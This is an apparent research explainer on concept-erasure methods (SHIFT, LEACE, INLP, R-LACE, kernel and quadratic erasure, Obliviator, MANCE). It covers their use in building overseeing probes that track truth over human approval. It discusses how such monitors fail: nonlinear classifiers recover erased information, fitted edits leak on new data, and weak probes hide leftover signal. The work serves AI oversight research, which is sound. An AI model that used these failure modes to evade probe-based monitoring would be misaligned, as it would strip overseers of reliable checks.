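A truth direction isn't always this stable. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B. They included prompts in which the user declares an "opposite day" and wants wrong answers, so that the direction wouldn't just track how the model was supposed to answer. Then they replayed conversations in which an AI talks about being conscious or describes the spiritual power of chakras. Answers to basic science questions stayed on the correct side of the direction, but for questions about the conversation's topic, the factual and non-factual answers swapped sides.

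A science fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. This may be why Sturgeon and colleagues, who also announced the role openly in their prompts, saw so little movement, but the two studies used different models and read different parts of the text. If developers erase human belief and keep a "truth" direction like the one in Gemma, that direction may sometimes represent what a character in the conversation would claim.

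### Two classifiers that give the same answers

Even if a model represents "people believe it" and "it is true" separately, someone has to decide which representation is which. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, called this the problem of discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers. Two classifiers are behaviorally identical on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. The task is to work out which would be more accurate on a wider range of inputs. Developers may inspect the classifiers' internal states, but they have no labeled examples on which the two disagree.

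Marks distinguished two versions of the problem. In the relaxed version, developers can see inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but not the right answers. PACE works in this setting because it uses untrusted examples. In the hard version, developers only have task data on which the classifiers agree.

In 2024, Marks and colleagues solved a simple case of the hard version with a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They wanted a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but in the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. On a balanced test set, its predictions matched gender 87% of the time and profession only 62%.

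SHIFT then proceeded in three steps:

1. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. People can often interpret these features more easily than the original numbers.
2. They calculated which features had the most causal influence on the classifier's answers, using only the ambiguous training data, and kept the top 67.
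3. A person looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it made more likely, and judged that 55 of the 67 concerned gender.

Switching off those 55 features raised accuracy on profession to 89%. Retraining the linear classifier on the same ambiguous data, with the features still off, raised it to 93%, the same accuracy as a classifier trained on balanced data. This procedure is concept erasure followed by training a probe, except that a person chose what to erase by reading about the features.

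A commenter suspected that the autoencoders had supplied the missing information, since they were trained on general web text, which presumably includes male nurses. Marks disagreed and strongly expected the features to be about as easy to interpret from the ambiguous biographies alone. Those biographies couldn't rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but Marks considered that hypothesis "a bit crazy".

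The hypothesis isn't crazy when the two concepts are truth and human belief. Marks expected that if someone applied SHIFT to this problem, the first two steps would go mostly fine and the third would "completely fail". It is hard to see how anyone would distinguish a feature for "true according to smart humans" from a feature for "true", because the person who reads the examples has human beliefs too. A false statement that every informed person accepts looks true to the reader, so it seems to fit either label. The reader can do better with mistakes that people no longer make, or that only less informed people make, but must then assume that the same feature covers the reader's own mistakes.

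Marks proposed interpreting a feature by its role in the network's computation, including which features feed into it and which it affects, as well as by the texts that activate it. A commenter suggested this might reveal, for example, that a classifier determines the answer using a feature for how smart the questioner is, which would mean something has gone wrong. Marks also proposed choosing problems where the bad classifier must use something plainly suspicious. In the diamond vault, a classifier that predicts what people will see must always depend on the cameras, which should be much easier to recognize than the difference between two kinds of truth.

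### Where labels for human belief could come from

Developers don't have to interpret features if they can label examples of human belief directly. They have three main sources of labels, but each mixes belief with something else.

#### Questions that people get wrong

*TruthfulQA* (2021) contains 817 questions, many of which invite popular misconceptions. Labeling the misconceptions "people believe it" and comparing them with the correct answers would not separate belief from truth, because every believed answer would be false and every disbelieved answer would be true. The label would be the truth label with its sign reversed, so erasing it would erase truth.

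To separate belief from truth, developers need statements of all four kinds: true and believed, true and disbelieved, false and believed, and false and disbelieved. Sturgeon and colleagues built such a set for their historical characters, but they warn that probes may detect plausibility. Believed falsehoods still differ from other falsehoods in how plausible they sound and how often people write them down. It is also unclear whose beliefs count. People who answered the TruthfulQA questions as a human baseline were truthful 94% of the time, so a "popular" misconception may be rare among the evaluators a company employs.

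#### Prompts that state a belief

Developers can write "I think the answer is D" into any number of prompts and choose D at random, so that the stated belief is independent of the truth. But in *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), an experiment on why models agree with users, the user's opinion is always wrong, so a probe trained to detect that opinion could be detecting wrong answers instead. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a more careful design that first records the model's own answer and then adds a user who agrees or disagrees with it.

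A user's opinion, even a random one, gives the model more than information about the user. *BASIL* (2025) argues that a stated belief is also evidence about the answer, which a rational reader should take into account. Any claim in the prompt might have the same effect, whether or not it comes from the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests this by attributing the same false claim to different sources.

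*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) reports that models asked to confirm what a user believes often checked whether the belief was true instead. Adding a single instruction reduced these errors. Without it, activations labeled "what the user believes" may partly reflect the model's own check of the facts.

The beliefs that matter for oversight also differ from stated beliefs, because a model has to infer them from what a person can see. Steele and colleagues found that the two kinds fill largely the same slot. In base models, an edit trained on one kind had 74% to 97% of its usual effect on the other. In one instruction-tuned model, though, an edit trained on stated beliefs had only 47% of its usual effect on inferred ones. The same slot also holds facts, so the overlap doesn't show that erasing stated beliefs would remove inferred ones.

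#### Predicted measurements

PACE uses the third source, whether the measurements look good. Sensors or evaluators supply these labels without any theory of what anyone believes.

They confound belief with instrument readings. A person who watches a perfect video of the diamond may still be suspicious if the plan included buying a glass replica. After developers erase "the sensors look good", a classifier could still learn to predict that person's suspicion, and would then miss any theft that didn't make the person suspicious. Labels based on an engineer's verdicts are closer to belief, but they also reflect how she reached those verdicts. If she relies on a few simple tests, as the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues did, a direction fitted to her verdicts would include "passes the simple tests", which is also real evidence that a program works.

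## What linear erasure removes

The third premise of the argument for erasure is that an edit can remove the unwanted information, such as whether a program looks good to the engineer. Roger and colleagues tried the obvious method of training a linear classifier for that label and removing the direction it uses, but it failed.

A likely explanation comes from research on removing gender from representations of words and biographies. Gender has no special connection with human belief, but gender labels are plentiful, so researchers could check how much gender information each edit removed.

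### Guarding a concept against linear classifiers

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced linear guarding. A set of representations guards a concept if no linear classifier predicts the concept more accurately than always guessing the most common label. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) defined linear guardedness using loss, the penalty that a classifier is trained to minimize. Under this definition, no linear classifier can have a lower average loss than the best constant guess. If 70% of programs look good, the best constant guess might be to give every program a 0.7 probability of looking good.

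The definition covers every convex loss. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two scores is never greater than the average of their penalties. The usual losses for training linear probes, such as log loss and squared error, are convex.

The central result of *LEACE* is that linear guardedness is the same thing as equal averages. Let X be the representation and let Z be 1 for programs that look good and 0 for the rest. Write p for the share that look good, and μ₁ and μ₀ for the mean representations of the two groups. The covariance between X and Z, which measures how each number in the representation varies with the label, is then

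Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

So the covariance is zero exactly when the two means are equal. By the theorem, this happens exactly when the representation linearly guards the concept.

Suppose the two groups have the same mean. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum, so its average score for a group is the score it would give the group's mean. Both groups therefore have the same average score. Because the loss is convex, replacing every score with this average can't increase the average loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier.

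If the means differ, Cov(X, Z) isn't zero. The best constant guess under log loss gives every program the probability p, which is the same as a linear classifier that puts zero weight on each number in the representation. As the weights move away from zero, the loss initially changes at the rate −Cov(X, Z). A small step in the direction of Cov(X, Z) therefore gives a linear classifier with lower loss than the constant guess.

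When two groups have equal means, no linear classifier can get a lower loss than a constant guess, but one can still be more accurate. In the earlier two-number example, good-looking and bad-looking programs have the same average score after the edit, so the concept is linearly guarded. Yet the rule "anything above zero looks good" misclassifies only the fakes, so it is right about 80% of the good-looking programs and all of the bad-looking ones. Training with log loss wouldn't arrive at this rule, because the fakes' very low scores would add too much to the loss.

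*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same is true of AUROC. A linear probe trained to the optimum on guarded data gives every example the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. But another linear score may still rank the examples well. In the two-number example, the leftover number ranks good-looking programs above bad-looking ones with an AUROC of 0.8.

### Removing one classifier after another

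*Null It Out* also introduced a method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A classifier's nullspace is the set of representations to which its weights give a score of zero. The method repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Subtract from every representation the part that lies along the classifier's weights. The classifier now gives every example the same score.
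3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and go back to step 2 unless it does no better than guessing the most common label.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of word representations that predates large language models. They took the 7,500 words most associated with men, the 7,500 most associated with women and 7,500 neutral ones. At first, a linear classifier could tell the male words from the female words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%.

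Each round removes another dimension from the representation, along with anything else stored there. The researchers thought this was unavoidable because their results suggested that gender occupied dozens to hundreds of directions. Two years later, a team that included some of the same researchers showed that removing one direction was enough.

### A game between a classifier and an edit

The later method is called R-LACE, for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up a game in which a classifier tries to predict the concept while an edit tries to prevent it:

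min over θ, max over P: Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

Here xₙ is the representation of example n, yₙ is its label, θ is the classifier's list of weights, and ℓ is the loss. P is a projection that removes a fixed number of directions. Training the classifier minimizes the loss over θ, while the edit maximizes it over P. INLP, by contrast, finds the best classifier for the current data and removes its direction, without accounting for how well the next classifier will do.

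For linear regression, the researchers solved the game exactly, and the direction to remove is the covariance between the representations and the label. For classifiers trained with log loss, they had no such formula, and a direct search is difficult because a point halfway between two projections usually isn't a projection. They therefore let P be any weighted mixture of projections, which is the "relaxed" part of the name. Training alternates between a small change to θ that lowers the loss and a small change to P that raises it. After each change to P, the algorithm moves P to the nearest permitted mixture.

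The test used short biographies labeled with each person's gender and profession. BERT, an early language model, turned each biography into a representation, and the researchers trained linear classifiers on these representations to predict gender and to predict profession.

| Edit | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.14% |
| INLP, one direction | 98.98% | 79.09% |
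| INLP, 100 directions | 53.21% | 71.94% |
| R-LACE, one direction | 52.48% | 78.86% |
| Always guessing the most common label | 53.52% | 30.0% |

For hiding gender, the choice of direction mattered far more than the number of directions removed. Removing INLP's first direction had almost no effect, and by the time INLP had removed enough directions to hide gender, accuracy on profession had fallen by seven points. R-LACE hid gender just as well by removing a single direction, and reduced profession accuracy by only 0.28 points.

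### Why a classifier's direction is the wrong one to remove

Anyone who knows the theorem can find a good direction without playing a game. If guardedness means equal means, the edit should remove the difference between the means. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed exactly this under the name mean projection. It is the edit from the earlier two-number example. If w is the mean difference μ₁ − μ₀ scaled to length one, each representation x becomes

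x − (x · w)w

After this edit the two means differ by nothing, because their whole difference lay along w.

A trained classifier usually points somewhere else. Its job is to separate the groups, and to do that well it also has to cancel out other things that vary in the data. Consider four equally common programs whose representations have two numbers. The first number is the program's length, +1 for long and −1 for short. The second is how good the program looks (+1 or −1) plus its length, so the two numbers are correlated. (Belrose and colleagues use a similar four-point example.)

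| Program | Representation | Classifier's direction removed | Mean difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, looks good | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) |
| Short, looks good | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) |
| Long, looks bad | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Short, looks bad | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) |

The best linear classifier subtracts the first number from the second. This cancels the length and leaves +1 for both good-looking programs and −1 for both bad-looking ones. Its direction is (−1, 1). Projecting that direction out makes the classifier useless, but the good-looking programs now average (0.5, 0.5) and the bad-looking ones (−0.5, −0.5). A new classifier can use this difference to classify three of the four programs correctly.

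Before the edit, the two groups have means of (0, 1) and (0, −1), so mean projection removes the direction (0, 1). Both groups then have a mean of (0, 0), and no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess.

Because the first edit failed, INLP would train a second classifier. But only one direction is left, (1, 1), so removing it would turn all four representations into (0, 0), erasing length along with appearance. When representations have thousands of numbers, each round does much less damage, but INLP may need many rounds.

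Haghighatkhah and colleagues give another reason why a classifier's direction can miss, specific to the support vector machines used in the original INLP experiments. A support vector machine finds the widest gap between two groups, so only the points near the edge of each group affect the direction. Most points can move anywhere behind that edge without changing the direction, although moving them changes the group means.

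On the GloVe words, one mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP did, and it left each word's nearest neighbors more stable. INLP did better on some measures, including two tests of gender stereotypes, but following mean projection with projections in random directions gave the same improvements. The extra rounds of INLP apparently helped by blurring the representations in general, not by removing more gender information.

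### LEACE

Mean projection meets the theorem's condition, so it hides the concept from linear classifiers as completely as any edit can. But it may change more than necessary. In the four-program example, it deleted the second number, which also recorded the program's length.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalizes the means with the smallest change. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

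The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the original representation, r(x) is the edited one and μ is the mean over all examples.
- W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of X. It rescales and recombines the numbers so that each has a variance of one and no two are correlated.
- P is the orthogonal projection onto the direction of W Cov(X, Z), which is the covariance between representation and label after whitening.
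- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which reverses the whitening. (An ordinary inverse may not exist if some direction in the data has no variation.)

After whitening, the best least-squares classifier points in the same direction as the difference between the means, so removing one removes the other. The two directions differed in the example only because the classifier was canceling a correlated number, and whitened numbers are uncorrelated.

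For example, the long, good-looking program has the representation (1, 2). The mean representation of all four programs is (0, 0), so the first step, subtracting the mean, leaves (1, 2) unchanged.

1. Whitening turns (1, 2) into roughly (0.45, 1.34).
2. In whitened coordinates the concept's direction is (−0.45, 0.89). The part of the program's representation along it is (−0.45, 0.89), exactly one unit.
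3. Un-whitening turns this part into (0, 1).
4. Subtracting (0, 1) from the original (1, 2) leaves (1, 1).

The short, good-looking program becomes (−1, −1). Each bad-looking program ends up at the same point as the good-looking program of the same length, the long one at (1, 1) and the short one at (−1, −1). The erasure has removed appearance, and both numbers now represent length.

For a concept with two values, the formula can be rewritten in a way that makes it easier to see what the edit does. Let ẑ(x) be the best linear estimate of the label from the representation, in the least-squares sense. Then

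r(x) = x − Cov(X, Z) × (ẑ(x) − E[Z]) / Var(ẑ)

where E[Z] is the average label and Var(ẑ) is the variance of the estimate. LEACE uses the classifier's direction to measure how much of the concept a representation contains, then subtracts that amount along the mean difference. INLP uses the classifier's direction for both jobs, and mean projection uses the mean difference for both.

"Smallest" here means having the lowest average squared distance between the original and edited representations. LEACE is the smallest affine edit (one that multiplies the representation by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector) that equalizes the means. In the example, it moves every program's representation by one unit, so its average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for mean projection. Projecting out the classifier's direction would give an average of only 0.5, but it doesn't equalize the means. Belrose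 and colleagues also proved that the same edit is optimal for a broad class of distance measures, so developers don't need to decide which of the representation's numbers matter most.

A small change on this measure isn't necessarily a harmless one. The formula contains no information about what the representation is for, and if truth lies mostly along the direction that LEACE removes, truth goes too. (Some variants protect a chosen task.)

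Linear erasure seems to preserve the rest of a representation well when the erased concept has little to do with the content. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) used LEACE to remove a document's source or language from text representations. Before the edit, texts tended to group by language or source, even when they described the same event. In one multilingual search task, the edit raised the share of texts whose closest match was the correct counterpart from 0.18 to 0.83. Performance didn't fall on standard benchmarks that weren't used to fit the edit. This may not hold for erasing what humans would believe. A court decision has the same content in German and in French, but a program that looks good to an engineer usually is better than one that doesn't, so erasing the engineer's opinion may also remove information about the program's quality.

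### The gender-bias experiment

Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on BERT's representations of biographies. After LEACE, a logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close, but LEACE was about 100 times faster because it only evaluates a formula.

They then trained a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. Its accuracy was 79.3% on the original representations and 77.3% on the edited ones. To measure bias, they compared how often the classifier correctly identified women and men in each profession, then combined the differences across professions. This combined gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure. The correlation between a profession's gap and the share of women in it fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

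The edit removed more than half of the bias and lowered accuracy by two points, but some bias remained even though gender could no longer be predicted linearly. The theorem allows this because LEACE equalizes the average representations of men and women across all the biographies, while the bias measure compares men and women within a single profession, where their averages may still differ.

This result is encouraging for oversight because it suggests that erasing a concept changes what a later classifier relies on. But the researchers had reliable labels for gender and could independently measure whether the bias was gone. Developers who erase an engineer's belief would not have the correct answers for the programs that matter most.

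### An edit that isn't linear

LEACE is the smallest affine edit, but a more flexible edit can be smaller. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, derived the best one in a blog post and called it free-form LEACE. The edited representation may be any function of the original, as long as its covariance with the label is zero. For a concept with two values, the solution is

r(x) = x − Cov(X, Z) × (f(x) − E[Z]) / Var(f)

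where f(x) is the expected label given the representation, or in the code example the probability that a program with this representation looks good. The formula is the same as the second version of LEACE above, with f in place of the linear estimate ẑ. Free-form LEACE still subtracts along the mean difference, but it uses the best possible estimate of how much to subtract, and not just the best linear one.

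The average squared change is the squared length of Cov(X, Z) divided by the variance of the estimate. A better estimate can be more confident, so it varies more from example to example and the edit is smaller. In the four-program example, the linear estimate is already perfect, so the two edits are identical.

In practice, nobody knows f. Developers would have to estimate it, perhaps with a neural network, which is hard when the representation has thousands of numbers. If the estimate is wrong, the means generally won't come out equal. EleutherAI's demonstration uses a toy problem in which f has an exact formula, so it doesn't show how serious this difficulty would be for a real model. (An edit that also uses each example's true label can be smaller again, but EleutherAI warns that it can make the concept easier for nonlinear classifiers to extract.)

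Free-form LEACE uses a nonlinear function, but its guarantee is the same as LEACE's. It equalizes the means and therefore defeats linear classifiers only.

### What the guarantee leaves open

LEACE's guarantee applies to the examples that developers use to fit the edit. They compute the means and covariances from a sample, and new examples will have slightly different ones. He et al. measured the effect with 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using representations from four image models. On the fitting data, a linear probe for the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time. On photographs of other people, new linear probes had AUROCs between 0.538 and 0.554.

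This leftover signal is small, but its size depends on how much data developers have. In whitened coordinates, the remaining squared difference between the means is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. He and colleagues used representations of 768 numbers and had more than 160,000 photographs available. An engineer who has judged a few thousand programs, each represented by 2,560 numbers, should expect a larger leftover signal.

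More data of the same kind won't help if the edit is then applied to data of a different kind. Developers would fit the edit on programs that the engineer has read, then use it on programs too complicated for her. The edit always removes the same direction, so if the difference between good-looking and bad-looking programs lies along another direction in the harder cases, part of it will remain. Fan and colleagues' results on new benchmarks don't address this, because they show that the edited representations were still useful, not that the source or language was still hidden.

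A concept can also be guarded across the fitting data as a whole but not within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues noted in 2020 that gender may be guarded across all professions and still be linearly predictable among nurses. PACE depends on a similar gap, because appearance and truth coincide in the trusted set, so an edit that hid appearance there would also hide truth.

A larger gap is that nonlinear classifiers can still recover information that linear ones cannot. Suppose that after an edit every bad-looking program has a score of 0, while half of the good-looking ones have +1 and half have −1. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, but a classifier that uses the score's absolute value separates them perfectly.

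Real representations contain a lot of information of this kind. After 35 rounds of INLP on the GloVe words, a linear classifier identified gender no better than chance, but a neural network with one hidden layer still did so with 85.0% accuracy. Accuracy was 81.6% after mean projection and above 90% after R-LACE. In the CelebA experiment, small neural networks recovered the attributes LEACE had erased, with an AUROC between 0.863 and 0.903 on new photographs.

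Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advised in 2022 that only linear classifiers should receive the edited representations. Developers who train a linear probe can follow this advice. A classifier with several layers could recover much of what the edit was supposed to hide, and so could the later layers of the language model itself if developers edit an early layer and let the computation continue. (Belrose and colleagues' "concept scrubbing" edits every layer for this reason.)

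## Nonlinear erasure and how it is tested

LEACE gives two groups the same average representation, but the groups can still be easy to tell apart. One group may be more spread out than the other, as in the example where good-looking programs scored +1 or −1 and bad-looking ones scored 0. Or a concept may be predictable from two numbers together but not from either alone (an exclusive-or pattern).

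Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The first, a, is +1 for long programs and −1 for short ones. The second, b, is +1 for programs with comments and −1 for programs without. The engineer likes long programs with comments and short programs without them, and dislikes the other two kinds. If all four kinds are equally common, the average representation is (0, 0) both for the programs she likes and for those she dislikes, so LEACE leaves the representations unchanged.

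A network with only two hidden units can still predict her opinion perfectly. One unit computes a + b and the other computes −(a + b), and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The two outputs add up to 2 for every program she likes and 0 for every program she dislikes.

If the overseeing classifier is a deep network, it could reconstruct the engineer's opinion from patterns like this one and base its decisions on that opinion.

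### What each approach guarantees

In adversarial training, one network learns to predict the unwanted concept while another learns to change the representations so that the first one fails. R-LACE does the same with a linear classifier as the predictor. When the predictor is a deep network, its failure shows only that the edit defeated that particular network with that particular training. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) compared several existing methods, including an adversarial one, on representations from a fine-tuned BERT model. On each of three datasets, even the best of these methods left the concept 12 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance.

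#### Kernels

A kernel measures how similar two representations are, as if each had first been expanded into a longer list of features. In the example above, the longer list for a polynomial kernel of degree two includes the product a × b. This product is +1 for every program the engineer likes and −1 for every program she dislikes, so a linear edit of the longer list can remove her opinion.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, used R-LACE in this way to remove gender from GloVe word representations. They then trained a network to make the equivalent change to the original word representations. Before the edit, classifiers with any of the kernels identified gender with over 99% accuracy. After it, classifiers with the same kernel as the edit averaged 59% accuracy for polynomial kernels, 69% for Gaussian kernels and 75% for Laplace kernels, compared with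 about 50% for guessing.

The protection didn't extend to other nonlinear classifiers. A polynomial kernel with different settings recovered gender with 98% accuracy, and a network with one hidden layer did so with 97%, whichever kernel the researchers had used for the edit. According to Akbari and colleagues, this is because the edits only stop linear classifiers within one expanded list of features. A classifier that uses nonlinear patterns in that list, or expands the representations differently, can still detect the concept.

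The Gaussian-kernel edit that Ravfogel and colleagues applied to BERT's representations of biographies did little harm to other information. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell from 76.9% to 74.2% after the edit.

#### Quadratic erasure

Another approach extends LEACE from averages to covariances, which describe how much each number in a representation varies and how the numbers vary together. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, proved that if two groups have the same averages and covariances, no quadratic classifier can achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant guess. More generally, to block every polynomial classifier of degree N, an edit must equalize the groups' averages for every product of up to N of the representation's numbers.

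They also derived QLEACE, the smallest edit that equalizes means and covariances when the edit may treat each group differently. For a single number and two equally common groups, it changes each group's standard deviation to the average of the two standard deviations. If the scores of good-looking programs have a standard deviation of 3, those of bad-looking programs have a standard deviation of 1, and both average zero, the edit multiplies every good-looking program's score by 2/3 and doubles every bad-looking program's score.

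Developers can therefore apply the edit to a program only if they know which group it belongs to. This is a serious problem for oversight, because they would need the engineer's verdict on every program they want to classify, including those too complicated for her.

Treating the groups differently can also add information about the label. For example, if the scores were originally whole numbers, every bad-looking program now has an even score, while many good-looking ones have scores like 2/3 or 4/3. No quadratic classifier can use this information, but a more flexible network could.

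Quirke and Belrose saw this happen when they erased the class labels from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and trained new networks to classify the edited images. They measured difficulty by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when a network needs more data to learn the task. For a simple feedforward network, difficulty rose from 7.14 on the original images to 8.49 after LEACE and 11.41 after QLEACE. For ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network, it rose from 5.09 to 5.20 after LEACE but fell to 1.67 after QLEACE, which means QLEACE made the labels much easier for that network to learn.

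A variant that treats every image the same way can't add label information, but it removes only some of the quadratic information. In most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone. Quirke and Belrose concluded that known quadratic methods are unreliable and that people should use them with caution.

#### Matching whole distributions

If two groups have exactly the same distribution of representations, no classifier of any kind can tell them apart. One way to measure the remaining difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

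MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are random members of one group, y and y′ are random members of the other, and k is a kernel. The formula compares similarity within the groups with similarity between them. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the scores of 0 and ±1 described earlier, a Gaussian kernel of width one gives 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35, even though the means are equal.

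Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduced LEOPARD, which searches for a projection that minimizes this discrepancy. Developers choose how many dimensions to keep. The better version applies a form of LEACE first, because minimizing the discrepancy doesn't always remove strong linear signals. The researchers tested it on BERT's 768-dimensional representations of biographies and compared it with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that spread out the representations within each group.

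| Edit | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Always guessing the most common label | 53.5% | 33.5% |

When it kept 150 dimensions, LEOPARD preserved more information about professions than earlier methods did, but accuracy in predicting them still fell by over 14 points. When it kept 50, it preserved slightly less of this information than FaRM. LEACE reduces this accuracy far less on the same kind of data, but it hides gender only from linear classifiers.

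Using a projection to remove a nonlinear pattern tends to remove other information too. In the exclusive-or example, keeping only a program's length would make the two groups identical but would also delete all information about comments. On tweets labeled by dialect and sentiment, LEOPARD did worse than FaRM and KRaM at both hiding the dialect and preserving the sentiment.

### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues developed Obliviator, which allows the edit itself to be nonlinear. It measures how strongly the representations depend on the concept using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n examples, the estimate is

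HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

K contains the similarity between each pair of representations, L contains the similarity between each pair of labels, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large if examples with similar representations tend to have the same label. With suitable kernels and unlimited data, it is zero only if the representations and labels are statistically independent, in which case no classifier could predict the labels from the representations.

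Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. A small network learns to rewrite the representations so that they depend less on the unwanted concept. Its loss also rewards dependence on the original representations, on the previous round's representations and, if developers have them, on the labels for a task they want to preserve.
2. The algorithm looks for functions of the new representations that have zero covariance with the unwanted concept but vary strongly with the information to keep. The outputs of these functions become the input to the next round.

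Obliviator edits representations gradually, so the researchers could plot how much useful information was lost at each stage. They tested it on representations from BERT, GPT-2, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a small Llama model, and it brought accuracy at predicting the erased concept close to chance.

The edit's effect on sentiment prediction varied a lot. On a balanced set of tweets, a classifier predicted sentiment with 75.4% accuracy before the edit. This fell to 74.8% when the edit had reduced accuracy on dialect to 65%, and to 74.5% when accuracy on dialect was down to 55%. But when dialect and sentiment were strongly correlated, the same edit lowered accuracy on sentiment from 72.4% to 57.8%.

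Erasure takes much longer to finish than to start. Removing gender from BERT's representations without using profession labels lowered accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 70% in 22 seconds. Lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds, about two thirds of the total time.

Obliviator generally preserved more task information when it had labels for the task. In the gender experiments, those labels are professions, and every biography has one. For oversight, the task is judging what is true, and developers have reliable labels only for cases they can check.

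### MANCE

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tried to limit the damage in a different way. They argue that the representations of ordinary inputs occupy only a small, structured part of the available space, which they call a manifold. If an edit moves a representation out of this region, it may disturb many other concepts. MANCE (manifold aware concept erasure) therefore keeps each edit close to the region:

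1. For each representation, it finds the nearest unedited representations and works out the main directions in which they vary.
2. It trains a small neural network to predict the unwanted concept and calculates which change to the representation would most affect the prediction.
3. It keeps only the part of that change that lies along the local directions, and gives more weight to directions in which the neighbors vary more.
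4. It removes some of the representation's component along the resulting direction. The step can't be longer than a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbors.

The algorithm repeats this many times and trains a new network every eight rounds, because removing one signal may expose another. The best version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most.

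The researchers tested 13 language models with between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters. For each model they erased three concepts, which gave 39 settings. They checked the damage to other information by how well a probe could still predict a related control concept:

- sycophancy, with the preferred answer as the control
- gender, with profession as the control
- the safety of a response, with its helpfulness as the control

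They then capped the loss in control accuracy and reported the best erasure each method achieved within that cap. In the table below, leakage is a new nonlinear probe's accuracy on the erased concept minus chance accuracy, in percentage points. The averages cover only the settings where a method stayed within the cap.

| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | Settings within limit | Leakage, 5-point limit | Settings within limit |
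|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 18.6 | 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 38 | 13.7 | 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 39 | 4.0 | 39 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 5.7 | 20 | 10.0 | 32 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 | 0.0 | 38 |

The methods differed most on gender. With the five-point limit, MANCE++ reached chance on 12 of the 13 models and Obliviator on none. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, is the concept closest to human approval, and linear methods had already removed it. This is encouraging for erasing approval, though a user's stated view is probably much easier to find than an opinion the model has to infer.

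The size of MANCE++'s lead over Obliviator is uncertain. In another comparison in the same paper, Obliviator is within the one-point limit in only 13 of the 39 settings, with no leakage in any of them. The evidence for the manifold constraint is also weaker than it looks. The version without the constraint used one fixed step size for every representation, so some of the difference may come from adjusting the step size to each representation.

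### Agents that search for algorithms

In another experiment, researchers asked language-model agents to invent better erasure algorithms than current ones under the same constraints. The agents' algorithms hid concepts from nonlinear probes better than LEACE does, with equally targeted edits. Beating LEACE on this measure is fairly easy, because LEACE doesn't try to defeat nonlinear classifiers. Still, the result suggests that agents can make progress on erasure when they have a clear metric to improve.

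A search like this also makes the choice of metric more important, because it will favor any algorithm that scores well, including one that hides the concept only from the probes used in the test.

### How a test of erasure can mislead

Researchers usually test an edit by training a new probe to predict the erased concept. If the probe fails, the information may be gone, or the probe may be too weak to detect it.

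Akbari and colleagues found the second case when they tested a simplified version of Obliviator, a single network with four hidden layers. After this edit, neural-network probes could predict gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel predicted it correctly about 80% of the time. When the researchers compressed the edited representations to fewer dimensions and retrained the neural-network probes, the probes did about as well as the support vector machine. The edit had left the information in place, but in a form that was hard for the probes to learn from.

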